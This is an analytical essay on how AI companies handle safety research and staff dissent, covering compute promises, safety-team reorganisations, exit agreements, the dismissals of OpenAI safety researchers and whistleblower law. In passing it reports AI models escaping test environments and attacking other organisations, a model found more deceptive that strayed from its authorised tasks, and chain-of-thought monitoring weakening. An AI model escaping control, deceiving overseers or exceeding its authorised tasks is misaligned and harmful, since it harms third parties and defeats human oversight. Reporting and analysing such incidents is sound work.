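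When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, he wrote that the company was now so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He also called some restrictions reasonable and said he had helped write several versions of them, which makes his complaint more persuasive than one from someone who objected to any review.

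Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, made a similar complaint in 2025. He left in September and told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm, Wired reported in December. Most AI safety researchers don't study job losses, but they are a harm that OpenAI's products could cause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was also responsible for outcomes because it puts the technology into the world. His argument is a good reason for OpenAI to take other action in addition to publishing research, but it doesn't justify publishing less.

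The evidence about Google in 2020 is better than the evidence about OpenAI, because reporters could compare a Google draft with the published paper. Nobody has produced an OpenAI draft and published paper for a similar comparison. Three people who knew OpenAI's publication process well found it restrictive, but their accounts don't show which findings reviewers removed.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

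Safety researchers at an AI developer depend on the company's graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company also needs to build and run its products. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, a researcher may have to train and test many versions of a large model. Her managers can stop the experiment by refusing her the GPUs, without objecting to the research question.

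In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over a period of four years. The team's leaders, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

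Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI commented.

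The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage of chips had stopped the more ambitious projects.

The same source said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. The table shows how much computing power the team would have received under each reading if OpenAI had secured 100 units a year by July 2023. The last row shows one version of a promise to deliver most of the team's share at the end.

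| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under every interpretation, the promise was also tied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's capacity had tripled, five units would have been less than 2% of the new total.

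According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware. If those are shares of the 2023 total, OpenAI broke its promise on the first two readings but not on the last. Even the last reading does little to defend the company, because it closed the team after ten months, long before the large final share was due.

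Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

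Every research team at an AI developer competes for scarce chips, so refusing a team's request for them does not by itself show that managers disliked its research. But the safety team was promised a fixed share so that it would not have to compete. If it still needed a senior manager's backing to get its chips, the promise gave it little protection.

OpenAI also had a scientific argument for spending less on the team. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", and emphasised testing models under development over theories about how to make future ones safe. Many safety researchers would agree with them. In August 2024, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". That promise is much easier to keep, because the 20% could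 include tests and monitoring that OpenAI needs for its products anyway. In the New Yorker's 2026 article, he said that his instincts differed from much traditional thinking about AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones.

### Moving safety teams

Managers can also change a team's work by changing its boss. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". TechCrunch reported that OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation.

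In a larger change that summer, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Achiam soon left too, as did the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had joined less than a year earlier. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported these exits along with those of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, as OpenAI prepared for an expected public offering. The company had therefore not singled out its safety leaders, but it was replacing them just as investors were about to scrutinize its revenue.

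Chen justified the merger by saying that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". If a separate safety team discovers two weeks before launch that a model lies about having finished its work, the company can patch the model, delay it or release it with the fault. A safety researcher who worked beside the people training the model might have noticed the lies months earlier, traced them to a reward for claiming success, and changed the reward. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for integration when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division in 2024, but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

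Critics of the 2026 merger say a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay or block a product. Glaese now answers for research as well as safety. She may balance the two fairly, but a safety researcher who thinks she hasn't would have to appeal to someone above both her and her manager, Chen, who also runs research. That might be the board's safety committee.

In 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026, it announced that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the global affairs organisation, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team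 would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that staff also feared losing access.

| Move | Access to models in training | The new boss's other interest |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Responsible AI teams to DeepMind, 2024 | Closer | Building models |
| OpenAI's Superalignment staff to research, 2024 | Closer | Building models |
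| OpenAI's safety teams to Glaese, 2026 | Closer | Building models |
| Google's team of 90 to global affairs, 2026 | Probably further away | Lobbying and public policy |

The last move, out of DeepMind, is the hardest to defend and conflicts with Google's own reasoning from 2024. It might have made the team more independent if its new superiors had no stake in the results, but they lobby governments and so care a great deal about how a finding will look to a regulator. The team risks losing the advantage of integration without becoming more independent.

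However, the change may be smaller than it sounds. DeepMind had already put its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams under one executive, a former general counsel, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. Global affairs could also suit the team if most of its work is now on policy and compliance. The effect of the move depends largely on whether team members can still test a model before launch, and whom they can tell if it fails.

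### Testing against a launch date

A launch date limits how much safety researchers can learn even when nobody interferes with their work. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks, and a team can run 200 a day. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n tasks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

In five days the team can run 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 63% chance of seeing the problem. In the other 37% of cases, it would honestly report that it had found nothing. Extending the work to 15 days would raise the chance of seeing the problem to 95%. Doubling the chips for the five days would raise it to 86%, so a manager who refuses chips does much the same damage as one who refuses time.

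OpenAI's staff complained about rushed testing well before 2026. The Washington Post reported that the company compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week in May 2024 and invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

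In the most serious case, which became public on 29 September 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations.

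The Times saw the messages, so this evidence is better than a former employee's recollection. The claim that OpenAI did nothing rests on the two employees' accounts. Drew Pusateri, the company's spokesman, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, so tight schedules at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

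OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. This makes the employees' warning look well founded, since they had asked about monitoring in particular. It doesn't prove that the company could have prevented the attack, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it should catch. Even so, the executives reportedly responded to the warning by talking about the launch date, when they could have defended the monitoring if they believed it was good enough.

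### A shelved model and a delayed training run

OpenAI has also put a safety finding ahead of a launch. In late September 2026, it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, the safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models.

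This is evidence for Chen's side of the argument about integration. Jain's teams reported to the research division, yet OpenAI withheld a model the division had built after it failed their tests. But OpenAI made that decision after the Hugging Face attack, when 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company and it was preparing to sell shares. Another escape could have cost far more than delaying a model. The company's commercial interest and its safety findings may therefore have supported the same decision, and the case can't show which OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted. OpenAI also limited its losses by releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

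Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weaker evidence that researchers' findings can lead a company to change its schedule. It does show that a chief executive worried about safety can slow a company down before anything goes wrong.

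The six-week delay was also short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Kokotajlo now runs, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks may still be enough to fix security problems, but a company can accept such a delay fairly easily.

The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring were free to report their concern to people who could act on it, but those people put the schedule first. Jain's objection to GPT-6.1 Astra prevailed within a few months of the Hugging Face attack. Safety researchers may have had a good deal of influence in both cases, but influence depends on managers who listen, and independence matters when they don't. OpenAI did not have to change who made the final decision in either case, and the same executives could have decided both the other way.

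A published standard would give researchers somewhat more protection. If a company announces before testing that it will not release a model that deceives users more than a stated percentage of the time, executives can still release a model that fails, but they have to break the rule or change it in public. The standard works best if researchers can also publish the test result, because otherwise nobody outside the company will know that the model failed.

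Employees can also put pressure on managers. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. A company that depends on a few hundred researchers can't easily ignore that many of them.

The known cases probably make AI developers look more responsive than they are, because a company has more reason to announce that it shelved a model for safety than that it overruled a warning. The emails about monitoring became public only because someone showed them to reporters. Such disclosures may now be rarer. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

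## Confidentiality agreements, dismissals and staff silence

A company can leave a safety study unchanged and still keep its findings from the public if the people who know about them are not free to talk. Technology companies use confidentiality agreements, non-disparagement agreements and internal information policies to restrict what their staff say.

### What the rules forbid

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from revealing information the company has not made public, whether or not that information makes the company look bad. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based entirely on public facts. An internal information policy sets out who may see, copy and send particular information, and how. Employees sign the two agreements as contracts, but a company can usually change its policy without their signatures.

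Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model lies about its work in 12% of tests. If she resigns and posts the figure online, she breaks her confidentiality agreement. If she writes only that her former employer doesn't care enough about honesty, she reveals nothing confidential but breaks a non-disparagement agreement. If she still works there and sends the figure from her own phone to an outside evaluator, she may break the company's information policy, even if the evaluator was going to receive the figure anyway.

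| Rule | What it forbids | How long it usually lasts | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Revealing non-public information | Past the end of the job, often until the information is public | Lawsuit or dismissal |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the company | As long as the contract states, sometimes for life | Lawsuit, or loss of equity or severance pay |
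| Internal information policy | Handling information in ways the company has not approved | While the employee works there | Loss of access or dismissal |

Dismissal is the quickest of these penalties because the company does not have to go to court first. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, within limits set by laws against discrimination and retaliation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

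In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of the agreement or because they had no complaints.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of future profits. Under the company's documents, a departing employee who did not sign a release within 60 days could lose even her vested units, which she had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the organised sales where they could turn units into cash.

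Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who quit that April, refused to sign. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He also said he had not known about the provision that allowed it. Vox then found his signature on company documents from 2023 that contained such terms, though he may have signed them without reading every clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the clause also bound the company.

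Altman's point that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity is a weak defence, because the threat alone can silence people. If every departing employee had signed and kept quiet, OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel any.

OpenAI did not withdraw its confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that they said such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about the risks of their employers' work, and complains that they offered few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence of danger, but the signatories could hardly have given many details without breaking the agreements. They asked companies to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and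 not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

### The lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had a similar ban on criticism more than two years later. On 3 November 2026, the Washington Post reported that staff were protesting against a non-disparagement agreement that still applies after they leave. Many had signed it as a condition of employment, according to Wilkins, and dozens joined an internal discussion group about it, where some compared the company to the state in George Orwell's *1984*. Researchers also petitioned their managers to remove the clause from their contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

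Google told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the agreement against former staff. It has begun removing the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. New recruits are therefore freer to criticise DeepMind than long-serving colleagues, who probably know more about its risks.

A confidentiality agreement may not be enforceable, because British law overrides any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that meets certain legal conditions. An article arguing that Google releases its models too quickly might not meet those conditions, so a former employee in London who wrote one could not be sure of winning in court.

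One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is to "basically intimidate people". A lawyer may have copied it from a standard contract years ago, but it can still intimidate people. Suppose a former researcher sees a 5% chance that Google would sue her over an article, and expects her defence to cost £200,000. The expected cost of publishing is £10,000, and she gains nothing personally from the article. Google could remove this cost by releasing everyone in writing, as OpenAI did in 2024, whereas a statement that it does not plan to sue would leave it free to sue later.

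### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A monitor that reads this text can catch a model planning to cheat on a test, but only if the model writes its actual reasoning in a readable form. Korbak had worked on why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor in this way.

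Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. At OpenAI, he was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models. She then co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a position paper, written by researchers from across the industry, on monitoring chains of thought.

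Much of this work required them to talk to outsiders. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how its models had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

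The three gave different accounts on social media. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had gained access to an executive's email. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

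On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that could make the Astra model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to persuade companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

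Wang explained that she had permission to use an executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She says her mail program mixed the executive's messages with hers, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI said in the same statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

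### The Signal messages

Constantin has since written that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after it checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models that may not be trustworthy. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

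Signal deletes disappearing messages after a period that users choose. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, so its use is not evidence that a conversation contained secrets. But OpenAI had reason to object if the chats were about work. State attorneys general were investigating the company, and it might have had to preserve messages about the Hugging Face attack. It also could not check what its staff had told an outsider if the messages had been deleted.

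The Signal report does not obviously match the reasons Korbak and Wang say OpenAI gave them. Greenblatt did not work for METR, and a phone setting is unrelated to an executive's inbox. OpenAI may have had several reasons, as its phrase "pattern of misconduct" suggests. It may also have started with a general loss of trust and then looked for violations.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited their handling of information as the reason. Wang acknowledges opening a message she was not meant to read, and Balesni acknowledges sharing materials with outsiders after removing sensitive details. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the company's rules and whether those rules were the real reason for the dismissals. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats were still asking OpenAI what the researchers had shared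 and with whom.

OpenAI answers all of the researchers' points with the same general statement, so the table gives only the researchers' side and the evidence that could test it.

| Disputed point | The researchers' account | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | He followed the policies as they stood | Dated copies of the policies and his messages to METR |
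| Balesni's work with other companies | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details | The documents he sent, and statements from the managers and directors who knew |
| Wang's access to the inbox | She opened one message by accident and reported it | Access logs and her requests to the IT department |
| The Signal chats | They shared nothing confidential | Any surviving messages, and Greenblatt's account |
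| The real reason for the dismissals | Balesni believes it was their commitment to safety | How OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules |

Copies of the policies would be the easiest evidence to produce. OpenAI says its rules were clear, while the researchers say the company was developing policies for the investigation as it went along. A written rule dated before Korbak's messages would greatly strengthen OpenAI's case.

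The last row matters most and is the hardest to settle. An employer can dismiss a troublesome employee for a real violation that it would have overlooked in someone else. If engineers who used disappearing messages for other work received only a warning, the researchers' suspicion would look much better founded. Their suspicion fits Korbak and Balesni better than Wang, since her account of the inbox does not involve a disagreement about safety. But OpenAI's claim that the dismissals were not about safety concerns doesn't fully address Korbak's case, because communicating with METR was part of his safety work.

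Even if OpenAI's account is correct, it handled the dismissals badly because it didn't tell other employees which rule was at issue, and they needed to know that to avoid the same mistake. Companies often keep the reasons for a dismissal private to protect the people concerned and to avoid a lawsuit, and that is usually wise. But OpenAI could have named the rule without describing anyone's conduct.

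OpenAI had given a similar reason in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety and security document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a sensitive detail. He said such sharing was normal at the time, much as Balesni says of his own sharing. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of the claims Aschenbrenner had since made about its work.

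In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

These cases do not establish that OpenAI gets rid of critics, because the public hears mainly about contested dismissals. The cases about sharing information do suggest that vague rules put safety researchers at particular risk, since they often want outside experts to check their reasoning, while an engineer improving a product may never need to send a document outside the company.

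### The lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, alleges that the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes his allegations.

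Kim says he was one of xAI's first hires in 2024 and was in a key leadership position within months. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected the company to test its chatbot Grok properly for safety, but Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim alleges that Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. He also says he had raised concerns about discriminatory bias in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

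Kim accuses xAI and SpaceX of retaliation and wrongful discharge and is asking for an unspecified sum. His allegations are not court findings, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. He has a professional interest in the subject, since the non-profit Center for AI Safety named him president the week before he sued. That is a reason to look for evidence from other people, though it doesn't make his account false.

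The timing of Kim's dismissal is suggestive, but when Ba decided to dismiss him matters more. If Ba had written to colleagues about replacing Kim months before anyone scheduled the presentation, the timing would mean little. Through discovery, Kim could request any such messages, his performance reviews and drafts of the presentation.

Kim's complaint also differs from the OpenAI researchers' because he says he was carrying out the wishes of xAI's most powerful executive. If so, that executive's support did not protect him from his immediate boss. Kim alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law. He has a legal reason to frame it this way, because an employee who complains about unlawful conduct generally has a stronger claim than one who complains only about danger.

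### The 82% survey

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which 82% of people who work on AI said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% said this had happened more than once. Movchan Agency, which sponsored the survey and published it on its own blog, reported the 82% figure as silence about safety concerns, although it also covers concerns about capability and accuracy.

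The survey question, as Mousicos paraphrases it, covers much more than safety. The 82% would include an engineer who thought a sales demonstration exaggerated what a chatbot could do and let it pass, as well as a researcher who believed that a model could help someone build a weapon and said nothing. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases, though only the second involves silence about a serious danger.

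A figure of this size would not be unusual in other industries. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for a study published in 2003, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The sample was small and the question was different, so the two percentages do not show whether AI companies are better or worse than others, but they suggest that asking whether something has ever happened will produce a high number almost anywhere.

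The 82% figure is not worth relying on without the number of respondents, how Movchan found them, and the share who worked at frontier developers. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shop websites. Asked why they had kept quiet, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% feared losing equity or the chance to vest it. OpenAI's 2024 promise would not help much with the fear of losing equity, because it protected equity that had already vested, and employees who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested equity.

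The evidence that some staff stay silent is better than the evidence of how common this is. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, but they have an interest in the dispute and can't count the people who keep quiet. Hundreds of OpenAI employees were willing to speak together by signing the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, though they may have signed before the dismissals.

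OpenAI could measure the effect itself by comparing the number of safety reports made through its internal channels for raising concerns in the months before and after October. A fall would be a bad sign, although it could also mean the company had fixed some problems. An outside organisation could help by surveying all safety staff anonymously, with separate questions about danger, accuracy and exaggerated claims.

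### What secrecy protects

Companies need some secrecy so that attackers don't learn which behaviour a monitor misses and competitors don't copy expensive training methods. A leak can also harm safety research directly. Korbak and colleagues say the article about the Astra technique did this.

Colleagues also need to trust one another. An executive who expects her emails to appear in a newspaper will write fewer of them, and researchers will then know less about why she made a decision. OpenAI defended the dismissals on this ground, saying its work required "a high degree of trust". However, trust is a poor standard for dismissal, because employees can't check in advance which actions would break it.

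None of these reasons justifies a general non-disparagement agreement. People can criticise a company without revealing its secrets, and defamation law already allows the company to sue over damaging false statements of fact. Such an agreement makes more sense when two sides settle a lawsuit and both promise to stop attacking each other than when a researcher starts a job at DeepMind and has no dispute to settle.

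A company could protect security by listing the information that staff must not reveal, such as passwords, model weights and details of unfixed flaws. The ban on discussing a flaw could end once the company had fixed it. Until then, a researcher could say that a model had escaped and that the monitors had missed it, without explaining how.

Trade secrets need a different rule, because a company may never want to publish a training method. It could forbid staff to describe the method but let them report its effect on safety. For example, a researcher could say that people now find a model's reasoning harder to follow, but not which design change caused this. Competitors might guess the method from the effect, so the company would need time to object. If it had to object in writing within two weeks, it could not block the statement by never answering.

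Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside evaluators. A company could do this in one document that names the evaluators, lists what staff may share with each one, requires everyone to use work accounts that keep their messages, and bans disappearing messages for this work. With such rules in place, either Korbak could have shown that he had permission or OpenAI could have shown which rule he had broken.

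Getting written permission can be slow, which matters when a model has just attacked another company's servers. The technical contact would need standing permission to share most things immediately, with a log of what he sent so others could check it later. Detailed rules are also easy to break by accident, so the company should set out the penalties along with the rules. If Wang's account is right, she made one mistake with an inbox she had asked to have her access removed from, and she reported it within minutes, which would normally deserve a warning at most.

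## Laws that protect people who disclose safety research

An employer can withdraw a promise not to punish researchers, so many researchers want the protection written into law. The demand became public in June 2024, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. The signers complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signers stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

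The letter's signers addressed their requests to companies, and the most contested one would have protected staff who made confidential information public as a last resort. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) traces the main federal bill to the letter and to the OpenAI exit agreements that preceded it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave a similar reason for protecting AI staff: the models are complex and opaque, and regulators do little to oversee their development.

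The United States has no general whistleblower law for employees of private companies. To be protected, a researcher needs a statute that covers her, the information she discloses and the person she tells.

### Securities law

Two federal statutes protect people who report that a company has misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors. They may report suspected shareholder fraud and some related offences to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. If the company punishes an employee for reporting, she can complain to the Labor Department and win reinstatement, back pay and compensation.

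The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers anyone who reports a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including staff of private companies. It provides double back pay to employees who face retaliation, and a reward of 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not protect an employee from retaliation if he told only his employer.

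The SEC's Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone to stop a person from talking to SEC staff about a possible violation, or to hinder them, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the contractor KBR although it knew of nobody the agreement had silenced. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up any whistleblower reward. Whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair in 2024 about OpenAI's allegedly illegal agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Given the KBR case, OpenAI's defence that it never took back anyone's equity would carry little weight under this rule.

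Securities law protects investors, which limits its use to safety researchers. Frances Haugen could complain to the SEC because she argued that Facebook's public statements contradicted its research. If a company shelves a worrying study and has told investors nothing that the study contradicts, a researcher may have no securities violation to report.

### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior. SB 53, in force since January 2026, added protection for reporting certain dangers that don't involve lawbreaking.

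That protection applies to "covered employees". The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines them as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody yet knows how many people this includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, suggests that it could be everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. The definition excludes contractors, whom AI developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

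A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes an attack on a power grid that a criminal directs a model to carry out, regardless of how many people it threatens.

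The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The section on retaliation, also published by FindLaw, bars the company from punishing her for the disclosure or using any policy or contract to prevent it.

An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished her even without the report. She can recover her lawyers' fees and ask for an injunction, which stays in force while the company appeals. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant one. These remedies are worth much more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of annual revenue for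 a company with $500 million in revenue.

Developers above that revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must tell the person who made a report what they have done about it. Every quarter, they must share reports with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but to win a retaliation claim she also needs reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee who used the channel properly could therefore have no claim under this section if someone broke her anonymity.

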